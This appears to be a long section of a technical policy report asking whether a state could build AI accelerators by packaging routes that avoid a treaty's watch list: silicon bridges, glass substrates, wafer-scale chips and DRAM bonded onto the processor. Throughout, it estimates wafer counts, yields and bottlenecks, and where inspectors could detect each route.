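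Dies must be placed more accurately with a bridge, because each die has to meet contacts on both the bridge and the surrounding substrate or pillars. If a bridge sits 20 micrometres out of place and its contacts are 45 micrometres apart, a bump lands almost midway between two of them. When contacts are less than 25 micrometres apart, each bump holds so little solder that Ahmad and colleagues expect many more short circuits and open joints.

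A state would have no reason to go that far, because Intel's first generation of EMIB used 55-micrometre spacing and the HBM3 contacts in Kudo and colleagues' design are 73 micrometres apart.

### How few wafers the bridges need

Bridges are hard to track because a fab can make so many from one wafer. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

*N* = π*d*²/(4*A*) − π*d*/√(2*A*),

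where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the partial dies around the edge.

The formula gives about 15 interposers of 2,500 square millimetres per 300-millimetre wafer. The worked example divided the areas alone and got 28, so its figure of 83 interposer wafers for 1,000 accelerators should be about 154. Intel's 3-by-18-millimetre bridge has an area of 54 square millimetres, and about 1,200 fit on a wafer. The table below applies this to the newcomer in the worked example, with ten bridges in each package and the other yields unchanged.

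| | Silicon interposer | Silicon bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one piece | 2,500 mm² | 54 mm² |
| Pieces per wafer | 15 | 1,200 |
| Packages per wafer, before losses | 15 | 120 |
| Yield at 0.02 defects per cm² | 61% | 99% |
| Wafers for 1,000 accelerators | 154 | 12 |
| Wafers for 100,000 accelerators | 15,400 | 1,200 |

If half the substrates failed with their bridges inside, the newcomer would need twice as many bridge wafers, or about 24 for 1,000 accelerators. Fabs usually move wafers in boxes of 25, so one box would be enough.

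The bridge size is the least certain figure in this estimate. Intel's test bridge joins two full-size processor dies, and a bridge between a processor and memory could be smaller. If each bridge were 30 square millimetres, a wafer would yield about 2,200, enough for more than 200 packages. If each package instead needed 20 bridges of the larger size, output would halve to about 60 packages per wafer. The formula is also less suited to long dies than to squarish ones, and it ignores the strips lost to sawing. None of this changes the result much. The formula implies that interposers use 53 percent of the wafer's area and bridges use 93 percent, close to the 60 and 90 percent that Intel claims.

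Small dies also yield well in a process with many defects. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 95 percent of the bridges would work, compared with 8 percent of the large interposers. Each bridge fits easily within a single lithography exposure. An old fab that could not reliably make large interposers could therefore make good bridges, especially those without TSVs.

Using a watch list to track bridge wafers would require detecting one or two dozen among the thousands that such a fab might process each month for legitimate customers. Inspectors posted inside a declared fab might find them by checking what each batch was for, but they would have little chance of finding them by registering equipment.

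### What does not shrink

Smaller bridges do not reduce the embedding work. CoWoS-L still needs a molded interposer of 2,500 square millimetres, and because TSMC builds it on a round carrier, only about 15 fit on each one. The newcomer would have to process at least 94 carriers for its 1,000 accelerators. The line would also need equipment to plate tall copper pillars, place bridges precisely, mold a whole wafer and polish it flat. Fan-out plants already have some of this equipment, so it would be difficult to register without also covering many ordinary packagers.

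EMIB replaces the molded interposer with cavities in the substrate. Substrate makers work on large rectangular panels, often about 510 by 515 millimetres. One such panel would hold 42 packages the size of TSMC's test vehicle, which measures 70 by 76 millimetres. At a 50 percent yield, the newcomer would need about 67 panels.

That is a small order, but only a few companies could fill it, because few suppliers can make boards this large with this many layers, and fewer still have put bridges in them. The group is growing, however. *LG Innotek targets Intel EMIB substrate chain with SK Hynix samples* (Wang, 2026) reports that LG Innotek has sent early samples of EMIB substrates to SK hynix.

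Large substrates were scarce in late 2026 even for well-funded companies. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Substrate shortages emerge as AI chip market's new bottleneck* reports that Intel could not fully meet demand for server processors because it lacked substrates, and that it has since committed $5.3–6.1 billion to two supply agreements. Samsung Electro-Mechanics is building new lines, but the first will not start mass production until September 2028.

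In such a market, a new buyer of unusually large boards would stand out, and suppliers could report it. A state with its own substrate industry would not need to buy from them, but it would still have to learn to embed bridges. The 50 percent target of established suppliers suggests that its first attempts would go badly.

Some designs might eventually avoid embedding altogether. Ahmad and colleagues describe a proposal by Unimicron in which a thin bridge hangs beneath two dies that attach directly to an ordinary substrate. Unimicron has only simulated it. IBM has built a version, first gluing the dies together at their edges to keep the assembly rigid. A sample withstood more than 30 newtons in a bending test, compared with 0.2 newtons for an earlier design without the glue. Neither company's design has appeared in an accelerator, so an analyst can treat embedding as necessary for now and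 should check again in a few years.

### Whether the dies need a TC bonder

The number of TC bonders Intel owns is not evidence that mounting dies over bridges requires them. Patel (2022), in *Advanced Packaging Part 3*, reported that Intel owned nearly 300 and that a new plant in Malaysia would double the number. But Intel was also using them on many ordinary packages that didn't need them, because a spoiled processor cost far more than the extra machine time.

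Patel explains that a die over an EMIB bridge has bumps 55 micrometres apart in one area and 100 in another, with different amounts of solder. He judged that a manufacturer could in theory mount such dies without a thermocompression (TC) bonder, but that it is much easier with one. Intel has since moved further toward thermocompression. In 2025 it described a new process for large substrates that keeps the die and substrate closer in temperature, which improves yield and allows finer spacing over the bridges.

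There is less evidence on CoWoS-L. Patel wrote in 2022 that TSMC, unlike Intel, had not adopted thermocompression bonding for its processors, and Hu and colleagues' paper a year later does not settle whether CoWoS-L uses it. A molded interposer should be easier to work with than a substrate, because its microbumps can all be the same size and its wiring is still on a flat carrier when the dies are attached.

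Ovens can also work despite some warpage if the contacts are widely spaced. Ahmad and colleagues report that the optical-chip company Lightmatter used an oven to mount a silicon interposer of about 2,100 square millimetres on an organic substrate. The assembly bent by about 59 micrometres at 260°C, so Lightmatter held the substrate flat with a magnetic fixture, and more than 95 percent of the assemblies worked electrically. The contacts were 176 micrometres apart, more than three times the spacing over an early EMIB bridge.

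On this evidence, TC bonders are standard for EMIB but optional for CoWoS-L, where doing without them lowers yield by an amount that no published comparison has quantified. Intel's preference for TC bonders therefore doesn't show that every bridge package requires one.

Even if the requirement were strict, it would be of little use to inspectors. Patel puts a TC bonder's output at 500 to 1,000 dies an hour. The newcomer would have to mount about 14,000 processor dies and HBM stacks for its 1,000 accelerators, and one machine could do that in 28 hours at the slower rate. The same machine could mount enough for 100,000 accelerators in about four months of continuous running. As with RDL interposers, stacking the memory takes far more placements, so TC bonders are mainly useful as a check on HBM.

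Intel's fleet also complicates that check, because a register built from sales to memory makers would leave out several hundred TC bonders that Intel uses to mount processors. Intel developed these machines with its suppliers for its own packages, and it is unclear whether they could stack thin memory dies. Inspectors would have to register them too until someone establishes that they can't.

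## Glass-core substrates and glass interposers

In an accelerator package, glass can replace the resin and glass cloth currently used in the substrate's core, or the silicon used in the interposer. The core is the stiff middle layer of the substrate, with copper wiring on both faces. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that a glass core still needs metal-filled holes, called through-glass vias, to connect its two faces. A glass interposer is a thinner sheet than a glass core.

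Only a glass interposer directly replaces the silicon interposer on the packaging watch list. An accelerator with a glass core still needs either a silicon interposer, which inspectors can track, or a substitute such as silicon bridges, which avoids the watch list whether or not the core is glass. Companies often call both products "glass substrates", so an analyst has to check which one an announcement is about.

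### What glass improves

Organic cores warp more as packages get larger and hotter. Soldering heats a package to about 240–260°C, while glass stays solid to above 550°C. 聯合新聞網's *玻璃基板概念股全噴漲停！群創、友達搶進 專家示警：1環節卡死恐白忙* says that a 300-millimetre-square panel with its wiring in place warps by 50–200 micrometres with a glass core and 200–500 micrometres with an organic one. Manufacturers can also control how much the glass expands when heated by changing its composition. Tom's Hardware's *Glass substrate roadmaps examined* gives a range of 3 to 10 parts per million per degree, compared with 2.6 for silicon.

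Glass is also smooth, which makes fine wires easier to print, and it insulates well, so signals lose less energy. The touch-panel maker TPK simulated glass and organic substrates of equal stiffness and found that glass more than halved the signal loss at very high frequencies, according to 聯合新聞網's *宸鴻：先進封裝TGV擬2028年量產 TPCA先亮相* (2026). Georgia Tech has run stacked glass at 220 gigahertz with little loss. HBM4 signals at 12 gigabits a second reach only about 6 gigahertz, so an accelerator's memory links would probably benefit much less.

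Glass interposers warp about ten times as much as silicon ones because glass is less than half as stiff, according to *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (Sharma, Doppa and colleagues, 2025). According to the paper, warpage makes ordinary glass interposers impractical above a certain size. Flatness is therefore a reason to replace organic cores with glass, but not to replace silicon interposers.

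Glass also conducts heat about 130 times worse than silicon. This is a serious problem in the designs that Sharma and colleagues simulate, which bury small chips inside the glass. It should matter less in an ordinary accelerator, where a cold plate removes most of the heat from above. Glass interposers are attractive mainly because they are cheaper, since a factory can cut them from a large panel without using a silicon fab.

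### Making holes in glass

Production starts with a glass sheet, often 510 by 515 millimetres, in which the factory makes thousands of narrow holes. Hydrofluoric acid dissolves glass equally in every direction, so a hole gets wider as it gets deeper. The usual solution is to use very short laser pulses to weaken a thin column of glass where each hole will go, so that the acid dissolves that column much faster than the glass around it (Zhang and Liu, 2026, *Advances in Morphology Control of Through-Glass Via Wet Etching*).

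Some simple geometry shows how much this helps. Suppose the acid attacks both faces of a sheet of thickness *T* and dissolves the weakened glass *s* times as fast as the rest. It has to travel *T*/2 from each face to reach the middle. Meanwhile it widens the mouth of the hole by *T*/2*s* on every side, so the mouth ends up wider than the middle by

*T*/*s*.

Without the laser, *s* is 1, and a hole through 500 micrometres of glass would be at least 500 micrometres wide at the mouth. If *s* were 50, the mouth would be only 10 micrometres wider than the middle. Real holes taper more because fresh acid is slow to reach the middle. Zhang and Liu note that stronger acid does not solve the problem, since it also speeds up the reaction near the surface.

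Lee, Hugonnet and Park (2026), in *Nondestructive 3D Metrology of Through-Glass Via Geometry and Internal Wall Texture*, measured 192 holes made this way. Holes nominally 50 micrometres wide, in glass 150 micrometres thick, had an average wall roughness of 0.27 micrometres. Those nominally 100 micrometres wide, in glass 500 micrometres thick, had an average roughness of 0.84 micrometres. X-ray scans of some of the same holes gave noticeably different values, with an average difference of 0.16 micrometres in the smoother group, so the walls are difficult to measure.

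A glass interposer would not need the much narrower holes, down to 6 micrometres, that researchers have made. Signals between the processor and memory travel along the wiring on top of the glass, so the holes mainly carry power and outside connections down to the substrate. *HexaMesh* (2022) gives a spacing of 150 to 200 micrometres for the solder bumps under a silicon interposer. Holes 50 micrometres wide would fit that spacing comfortably.

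### Copper, wiring and cracks

Copper sticks poorly to glass. Park, Jo and colleagues explain in *Process Integration and Reliability Challenges of Through-Glass Vias for Glass-Based Advanced Packaging* (2026) that manufacturers first coat the holes in the glass with a metal such as titanium or chromium, then add a thin copper seed layer and fill the holes by electroplating. The usual coating method, sputtering, deposits metal along straight lines and may leave gaps deep inside a narrow hole. Copper won't grow properly where the seed layer is missing. The copper can also close the mouth of the hole too early and trap a void inside.

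An hourglass shape can make a hole easier to fill with copper. One team that Park and colleagues cite let the copper close at the narrow waist first, leaving two shallower holes that filled outwards without voids.

Later heating causes further problems because copper expands by about 17 parts per million per degree, more than the glass around it. During soldering, a copper column 500 micrometres long would grow about 1.6 micrometres more than the lowest-expansion glass if it could move freely. Because the glass holds it in place, the copper may crack the glass, pull away from the wall or push up into the wiring above. Some manufacturers try to reduce the stress by filling part of the hole with polymer or conductive paste, but these methods add steps or have less evidence of reliability.

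After filling the holes, the factory heats the panel to settle the copper, polishes it and adds the wiring with much the same build-up process used for panel-level RDLs. It then cuts the panel into separate substrates. A tiny crack at a cut edge can later split the whole part, and Wang (2026), in *LG Innotek tackles glass substrate microcrack issue*, calls microcracks one of the technology's toughest yield problems. Coating the edges has reduced the measured stress there from 95 to 49 megapascals.

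Handling can be just as destructive. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Absolics, which is building the first dedicated factory for glass substrates, broke hundreds of panels every couple of days during early tests.

A securities analyst who toured the Absolics line counted about 190 steps before inspection, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea's hidden AI race is made of glass* (2026). If 99.9 percent of parts survived each step, 83 percent would survive all 190. At 99.5 percent, only 39 percent would. Manufacturers have published few actual yields to compare with these figures, and little about wire widths on glass.

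### Samples, pilot lines and slipping dates

In August 2026, Tom's Hardware found no commercial product with a glass core. Over the following months, companies announced more samples and pilot lines, but the leading contender fell further behind.

Absolics, a US subsidiary of the South Korean company SKC, has a $600 million plant in Georgia. It planned mass production for 2024, then moved the date to 2025 and later to the end of 2026. On 28 October, SKC said that its main product for AI data centres was still in reliability testing. It now hopes to have the results, and to reach the yield that customers require for qualification, in the first half of 2027. *SKC, 유리기판 상용화 지연…내년 고객사 인증 수율 확보 목표* (김) reports that mass production requires a still higher yield and that SKC gave no date for it.

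The most relevant demonstration is a glass-core package that Intel presented in January 2026. It measures 78 by 77 millimetres and has ten wiring layers on each side and two EMIB bridges. The contacts are 45 micrometres apart, according to PurePC's *Intel przedstawia projekt szklanych substratów dla pakowania chipów EMIB* (2026), and Intel reported no microcracks. 莊, in *AI封裝革命引爆玻璃基板競賽！英特爾爭奪全球首個量產席位、韓中強敵環伺*, relays a Forbes report that Intel supplies glass substrates only in small batches, from a pilot line in Arizona. Forecasts for volume production range from 2026–2027 in PurePC's report to around 2030 in TrendForce's. The later date looks more plausible because Intel was still using a pilot line.

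In China, the display maker BOE has made the most progress. It announced on 15 October that it had delivered 24-layer glass-core samples, each more than 100 millimetres square, which had passed several reliability tests. DIGITIMES's *BOE's 24-layer glass substrates reach AI chip packaging trials* (2026) reports that customers were still validating them. By November BOE had a fully automated pilot line, according to 钛媒体's *京东方A：已拥有完备玻璃基封装载板制造工艺能力*. These are BOE's own claims, and passing some reliability tests does not mean a product is qualified. An analyst quoted in Yicai's *玻璃基封装元年，中国厂商的入场券和良率瓶颈* (2026) expects BOE to reach volume production in about 2028. Two other Chinese display makers, TCL and Tianma, had only begun preliminary research.

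Taiwanese display companies are at a similar stage. AUO fills the holes in glass from the US company Corning and adds the wiring. 林 reports in *玻璃基板量產，設備及特化助攻 輝達Feynman平台發表聲聲催* that AUO is sending samples to customers. TPK has finished a pilot line and plans to verify its process by the end of 2027.

Tom's Hardware gives the position of several other companies as of August:

| Company | Stage reached | Target |
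|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Samples from a pilot line; joint venture to build a plant | First production in late 2027 |
| LG Innotek | Prototypes | Production in 2027–2028 |
| Dai Nippon Printing | Pilot line for glass cores, with samples planned from early 2026 | Mass production in fiscal 2028 |
| Toppan | Pilot line for cores and interposers, due to start in July | None given |
| TSMC | Panel line without a commitment to glass | After 2030, by TrendForce's estimate |

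Toppan is the only company in that overview with a stated plan for glass interposers. *Reliability Assessment of Thermocompressed Epoxy Molding Compound through Glass via Interposer Architecture*, published in 2022, already called glass the most promising replacement for silicon interposers, but the recent rush of investment has gone mainly into glass cores.

Buyers are also considering glass while continuing to buy organic substrates. Korean media report that Nvidia is evaluating glass and could adopt it as early as 2028. But in October Samsung Electro-Mechanics (2026) announced a multi-year agreement to supply Nvidia with organic substrates, and it expects the volume to keep growing at a double-digit annual rate. Nvidia evidently doesn't expect glass to replace organic substrates soon.

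### The supply chain

*Glass substrates, TGV set to reshape 2027 advanced packaging race* (Han, 2026) divides the industry into suppliers of glass, hole drilling, copper filling and multilayer wiring. Inspectors would find other users at each stage. The last column is a judgement about where a new producer would struggle most.

| Stage | Who else uses the equipment or material | What may be scarce |
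|---|---|---|
| Glass sheet | Display makers | Glass that tolerates drilling and copper filling |
| Laser treatment and etching | Makers of display glass, optics and radio filters | Accurate machines for half-metre panels |
| Copper filling | Circuit-board and substrate makers | Recipes for filling deep holes without voids |
| Lithography and wiring | Display, substrate and fan-out plants | Fine wiring on large panels |
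| Cutting and inspection | Display makers | Reliable detection of microcracks |

The analyst in The Korea Herald's report describes the whole process as about 50 percent substrate manufacturing, 30 percent display manufacturing and 20 percent semiconductor manufacturing. Display makers already know how to move, coat and expose large sheets of glass without breaking them. If inspectors registered all the equipment for those tasks, most of their alerts would come from display factories.

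Laser drilling is the most distinctive stage, but the basic process has many innocent uses. Zhang and Liu list display glass and tiny optical parts among them. *Development of 3D Wafer Level Hermetic Packaging with Through Glass Vias (TGVs)* describes using the same combination of laser and acid to make a protective glass cap for a radio filter. Inspectors would do better to register only machines that can treat large panels accurately enough for packaging, though they would still need to check what each machine was producing.

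These machines were in demand in 2026. Chen (2026), in *E&R Engineering advances glass substrate pilot production to 2H27*, reports that the Taiwanese equipment maker said supply was tightening. More than one country may still be able to make the machines. Yicai reports that the Chinese company DR Laser has already shipped laser equipment for making holes in glass panels, while another Chinese company supplies plating chemicals in bulk.

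The glass itself may be harder for China to replace at first. In May 2026, BOE signed a three-year cooperation agreement with Corning, which also supplies packaging glass to TSMC. Irico, a Chinese maker of display glass, was still researching new uses and had not begun tests for chip packaging. Corning and its few competitors could report sales of glass made for through-glass vias, which would produce far fewer false alarms than reporting all display glass. This reporting would stop working if a state learned to make suitable glass in an existing display-glass plant.

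### Why a state would probably choose something else

A state might still be able to use glass on a small scale despite the commercial delays. At 42 substrates per panel, as in the bridge example, 1,000 accelerators would need only 24 panels before losses, or 62 at the 39 percent yield calculated above. A pilot line could probably make that many. The Absolics plant has a planned capacity of 12,000 square metres a year, enough for 100,000 such substrates in about 16 days with no losses.

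This route is doubtful mainly because a state would gain little from it. Companies want glass cores because their future packages are becoming too large for organic cores. A state can build smaller packages on organic substrates, with the RDL interposers that Amazon already uses. Glass would add fragile panels and difficult copper filling, and an RDL interposer already avoids every tracked tool that glass would avoid.

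Glass cores will probably become a viable route in about 2028, and glass interposers will take longer. SEMI, the semiconductor industry association, also expects no meaningful volume of glass-core substrates before then. Inspectors should still follow the pilot lines, because if glass becomes standard, display makers that have never packaged an accelerator will have much of the necessary equipment, and far more sites will be capable of the work.

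Attaching dies to glass is unlikely to expose a secret line. Sharma and colleagues' designs use microbumps, as silicon interposers do. Warpage might make it hard to attach dies to a large glass interposer in an oven, but one unregistered TC bonder would be enough for 1,000 accelerators.

Inspectors have a better chance of detecting a state's activity at the memory-stacking step, because glass does not change how the state obtains HBM. It still needs TC bonders unless it has a store of HBM or can make short stacks with ordinary flip-chip bonders.

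## Wafer-scale chips and memory bonded onto the processor

Some accelerators need no HBM. A wafer-scale chip keeps its data in memory that the fab prints among the processing cores, while a bonded design joins DRAM directly to the processor. Either could avoid both entries on the packaging watch list, since it has no HBM stacks to build or to connect through an interposer.

### One processor per wafer

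A fab normally leaves strips between the dies on a wafer so that a saw can cut the dies apart. To make a wafer-scale chip, it runs wires across those strips and keeps the dies together as a single processor. The US company Cerebras (2026) claims in its share prospectus to be the only company that has brought such a processor to market.

Cerebras's WSE-3 is a square 21.5 centimetres across, with an area of 46,225 square millimetres. Each exposure covers about 830 square millimetres, so TSMC needs at least 56 exposures to print the whole chip. Cerebras worked with TSMC to develop the manufacturing process, including the wires that cross the strips between exposed areas.

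At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, Cerebras's WSE-3 chip would have 46 defects on average. By the yield formula for large pieces of silicon, the chance of it having none would be about one in 10²⁰. Cerebras therefore includes spare cores, and the chip shuts off faulty cores and routes data around them. ETN's *Maailman suurin siru tulee Suomeen*, a Finnish news report, says that the WSE-3 has 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are in use. If each defect disabled one core, 46 defects would use up less than 0.1 percent of the 70,000 spares.

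Some defects do more damage, for example by shorting the power wiring, and a spare core may only help if it is close to the faulty one. But the margin is large enough that a wafer-scale design might suit a fab with a poor process. At one defect per square centimetre, only about 1 in 3,000 ordinary dies of 800 square millimetres would be free of defects. A wafer-scale chip would lose roughly 460 cores. (Makers of ordinary processors also include some spare cores, so they would do better than 1 in 3,000.)

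The memory on the wafer is SRAM, a fast type that ordinary processors use for small amounts of data they need immediately. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*, a 2026 study of scientific computing, describes 48 kilobytes of SRAM beside each core, or about 44 gigabytes across the wafer. Each core exchanges data directly with only its four neighbours.

SRAM takes up much more area per bit than DRAM, and newer manufacturing processes do little to help. AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* lists 18 gigabytes of on-chip memory for the first generation, made with a 16-nanometre process, and 40 gigabytes for the second, made at 7 nanometres. Moving to 5 nanometres for the WSE-3 added only 4 gigabytes. A state limited to a 7-nanometre process would therefore lose speed but little memory.

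### Power, cooling and connectors

A finished wafer still needs some form of packaging. ASE adds redistribution layers, and Cerebras does the final packaging, assembly and testing at its own site in California.

Heat makes this difficult because silicon expands less than the board it is attached to. If Cerebras fixed the wafer rigidly to a board that expanded as much as copper, warming both by 60°C would make the board grow about 90 micrometres more than the silicon at each edge. That could crack the wafer or break its connections, so Cerebras developed its own materials and assembly methods to tolerate the movement.

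The wafer also uses a lot of power. The system built around the second-generation chip draws up to 23 kilowatts, according to Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*. IEEE Spectrum's *Cerebras Unveils Its Next Waferscale AI Chip* reports that the WSE-3 uses about the same.

Cerebras launched its current system, the CS-4, in August 2026 and says it delivers twice as much power to each wafer (Cerebras, 2026). Power converters, liquid cooling and data connections sit in a module built around the wafer. Tom's Hardware reports that a copper bar feeds power directly into the back of the wafer, without a circuit board or package substrate. A state copying this design would therefore not need the large substrates that were in short supply in 2026, but it would have to develop the power and cooling module.

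### What the current system can do

Each CS-4 contains three WSE-3 Turbo wafers. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) explain that the Turbo is the same 5-nanometre design running on more power at a higher clock speed. The specifications below come from StorageReview and Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026), except the last row, which is an estimate. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes, and a petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second.

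| | One WSE-3 Turbo | CS-4 (three wafers) |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 46,225 mm² | 138,675 mm² |
| Memory on the wafer | 44 GB | 132 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 43.2 PB/s | 129.6 PB/s |
| Advertised 16-bit compute | 250 petaflops | 750 petaflops |
| Estimated 16-bit compute without sparsity | 30 petaflops | 90 petaflops |

The advertised compute figure assumes sparsity, meaning it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Cerebras has not published a figure without sparsity. Gwennap gives 7.5 petaflops for the second generation, apparently without sparsity. Performance has doubled twice since then, which suggests about 15 petaflops for the WSE-3 and 30 for the Turbo. On that basis, one wafer is equivalent to 15 to 30 H100s, whereas the Turbo's advertised figure would imply about 250.

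The wafer has about 13,000 times the bandwidth of the H100 example but only about half the memory of one H100. To generate text quickly, a Cerebras system has to keep all of a model's weights (its learned numbers) in SRAM, spread over several wafers if necessary. With *P* billion parameters stored in *b* bytes each, the weights take up *P·b* gigabytes and need at least *P·b*/44 wafers, rounded up.

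| Model | Wafers with 16-bit weights | Wafers with 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 11 | 6 |
| A model with 10 trillion parameters | 455 | 228 |

According to ETN, a 70-billion-parameter model also needs four systems. These figures are minimums, because the systems must store working data for each conversation as well. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a single rack of accelerators, has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, just about enough to hold the 16-bit weights of the largest model in the table.

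The small memory restricts training less. An external memory system of up to 1.2 petabytes can hold the weights and send them to the wafer as needed. This works because a training run uses each weight on many pieces of text at once.

### Evidence on speed and training

Researchers have tested inference (running a finished model) on real Cerebras hardware. *WaferLLM* (2025) reports generating text 38 times as fast as vLLM, a standard program for running models on GPUs, and producing 1.7 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) per unit of energy. The team ran complete models of 8 and 13 billion parameters, but only some layers of models with 34 billion or more, which would not fit on one wafer at 16 bits per parameter.

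Cerebras reports 2,457 tokens a second for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, about 15 times as fast as the best of four cloud services using GPUs. Cerebras measured this speed itself, although in 2024 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis called the company's service the fastest it had ever tested. The company also claims 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of an Nvidia B200. The gain in speed is much smaller than the gain in bandwidth, which shows that other limits take over once memory stops being the bottleneck.

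The evidence on training comes mainly from Cerebras and its customers. The drug company GSK says it trained some biological models ten times as fast on Cerebras systems as on GPUs. Cerebras told IEEE Spectrum that 2,048 WSE-3 systems could train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in one day. Meta trained Llama 2, its model of that size at the time, on about 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. To finish in one day, each system would have to sustain 4.7 petaflops, about a third of the estimated 15, so the claim is plausible.

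At 4.7 petaflops each, 64 Cerebras systems would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days. Cerebras was already installing a cluster of that size in Dallas in March 2024. The company may well be overstating how efficiently its systems work together, but even at half that speed they would reach the limit in two and a half months.

### How widely customers use it

Wafer-scale chips were a small part of the market in 2026. The May prospectus reports more than 100 exaflops (100,000 petaflops) of deployed computing. If all of this came from WSE-3 wafers at their advertised 125 petaflops each, there were at least 800 wafers, equivalent to about 12,000 H100s.

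Cerebras's sales are growing quickly. OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity from it over three years, enough to power about 33,000 wafers at 23 kilowatts each if the wafers used all of the power. CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026) puts the company's outstanding orders at $26.1 billion at the end of September, compared with expected 2026 revenue of less than $1 billion. Cerebras did not have enough capacity to support a broad launch of OpenAI's fastest service.

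Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) say that until about six months before the share sale, they thought the design's weaknesses were too serious to overcome. Many customers still use the design together with HBM. In a joint product that Cerebras announced with Nvidia, GPUs process the user's prompt and Cerebras wafers generate the answer.

### The verdict on wafer-scale chips

A wafer-scale chip avoids the packaging watch list completely. ASE uses ordinary fan-out equipment even for the redistribution layers it adds. The chip also has no HBM, which inspectors might otherwise look for.

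The main drawback is the number of advanced logic wafers needed, since each processor uses a whole one. The approximation used for silicon bridges gives 64 dies of 800 square millimetres per wafer. At a 60 percent yield, about 38 of them would work, and each could be roughly equivalent to an H100. The same wafer made into a WSE-3 or a Turbo would provide 15 or 30 H100-equivalents, respectively. A state would therefore need 34 to 67 good wafer-scale chips for 1,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 26 wafers of ordinary dies. Those chips would still take only two or three boxes of wafers, but the wafers would have to come from an advanced fab, where inspectors could count them.

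A state would probably need years to develop a wafer-scale design. Cerebras started in 2016 and shipped its first system in 2020, with TSMC's help throughout. Cerebras warns investors that switching to another fab would require new processes. Inspectors at a fab could also look for designs with wires that cross the saw lines, which ordinary chips don't need.

### Wafer-size packages of separate dies

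Wafer-scale chips are easy to confuse with packages of about the same size. TSMC's system-on-wafer and Tesla's "training tile" for its Dojo supercomputer both start with separate dies. The manufacturer tests the dies, discards the bad ones and connects the rest with wiring that covers the area of a wafer. Tesla's tile has 25 processor dies.

This avoids wires across the saw lines, but it brings back assembly losses. If each of 25 dies had a 99 percent chance of joining successfully, only 78 percent of packages would have no bad joins. A state would also have to place dies precisely and make fine wiring over a very large area.

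For monitoring purposes, these packages resemble very large RDL interposers, because fan-out equipment makes their wiring. If the dies rely on their own SRAM, as in Tesla's tile, the route needs no TC bonders either. Inspectors should therefore check what kind of memory a wafer-size package uses before deciding which tools to monitor.

### Bonding DRAM to the processor

DRAM can hold far more data than SRAM in the same area. Tom's Hardware reports that Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on its wafers in the CS-6, two generations after the current system. The memory dies in SK hynix's eight-layer experiment measured about 100 square millimetres. If they held 16 gigabits each, like those in the company's HBM3, one layer of equally dense DRAM covering a whole WSE-3 would hold about 920 gigabytes, so weights that now need 11 wafers would fit on one.

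Engineers can attach DRAM to logic by hybrid bonding, which directly joins copper pads and the insulator around them. The DRAM and logic wafers both have copper pads set into silicon dioxide. The manufacturer polishes the wafers until they are extremely flat and the copper lies slightly below the insulator. It then treats the surfaces with plasma, aligns the wafers and presses them together, which bonds the insulator at around room temperature. Finally, it heats the pair so that the copper expands across the gap and fuses.

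The polishing has to be very precise. A copper pad 1 micrometre deep grows by only about 5 nanometres when heated by 280°C, so a pad that sits much further than that below the surface will not reach the one opposite. A speck of dust can also hold the surfaces apart and spoil many connections around it.

The pads can be much closer together than solder bumps. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) gives a spacing of 3 micrometres and 110,000 connections per square millimetre, 100 to 400 times as many as the microbumps on an interposer. It puts the energy for reading memory at 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit, 77 to 83 percent less than HBM. At the H100 example's 3.3 terabytes a second, that would cut the power used to read memory from about 100 watts to about 20.

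To add more layers, the manufacturer thins each DRAM wafer and connects it to the next through small TSVs. A multilayer design therefore still needs equipment for making TSVs, but not a TC bonder.

*LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) also describes packages that still use a silicon interposer, to connect hybrid-bonded stacks to other dies or to HBM. To avoid the interposer, a state would have to settle for a single bonded stack or use another substitute to connect several.

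### Limits on capacity and heat

The area of the processor limits how much DRAM fits on top of it. At the density of SK hynix's HBM3, a layer covering an 800-square-millimetre processor would hold about 16 gigabytes. Four layers would hold about 64 gigabytes, compared with 80 gigabytes for an H100. A maker with older DRAM technology would fit less.

Yield is another problem when a manufacturer bonds whole wafers. If 60 percent of the processors and 90 percent of the dies in each DRAM layer worked, only 39 percent of stacks with four DRAM layers would work, even with perfect bonding. Bonding tested dies one at a time requires a different machine, which must place each die very accurately and keep it extremely clean.

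Heat is probably the most serious limit for training. DRAM loses its data faster when it gets hot, and in this design it lies against the hottest part of the accelerator. *Tasa* (2025) cites a finding that heat causes 55 percent of problems in stacked chips, and says designers have to hold these chips to tighter power limits than flat ones.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) suggests running the processor slowly and at low voltage. That works for generating text, which needs a lot of memory bandwidth but relatively little computing. Training needs much more computing, so a bonded accelerator could perform well in an inference test and still be worth only a fraction of an H100 under a treaty that limits training.

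### Performance claims from China

Much of the interest in this route comes from China. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an accelerator called Helios. The team includes researchers from Peking University and engineers from Xi'an UniIC, a Chinese memory company. They report that Helios would run language models 3.25 times as fast as existing designs on average, with 3.36 times the energy efficiency.

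Helios is a proposed design, so these figures are not measurements from a working product. They also apply only to inference, and some of the gain comes from better ways of dividing work among cores.

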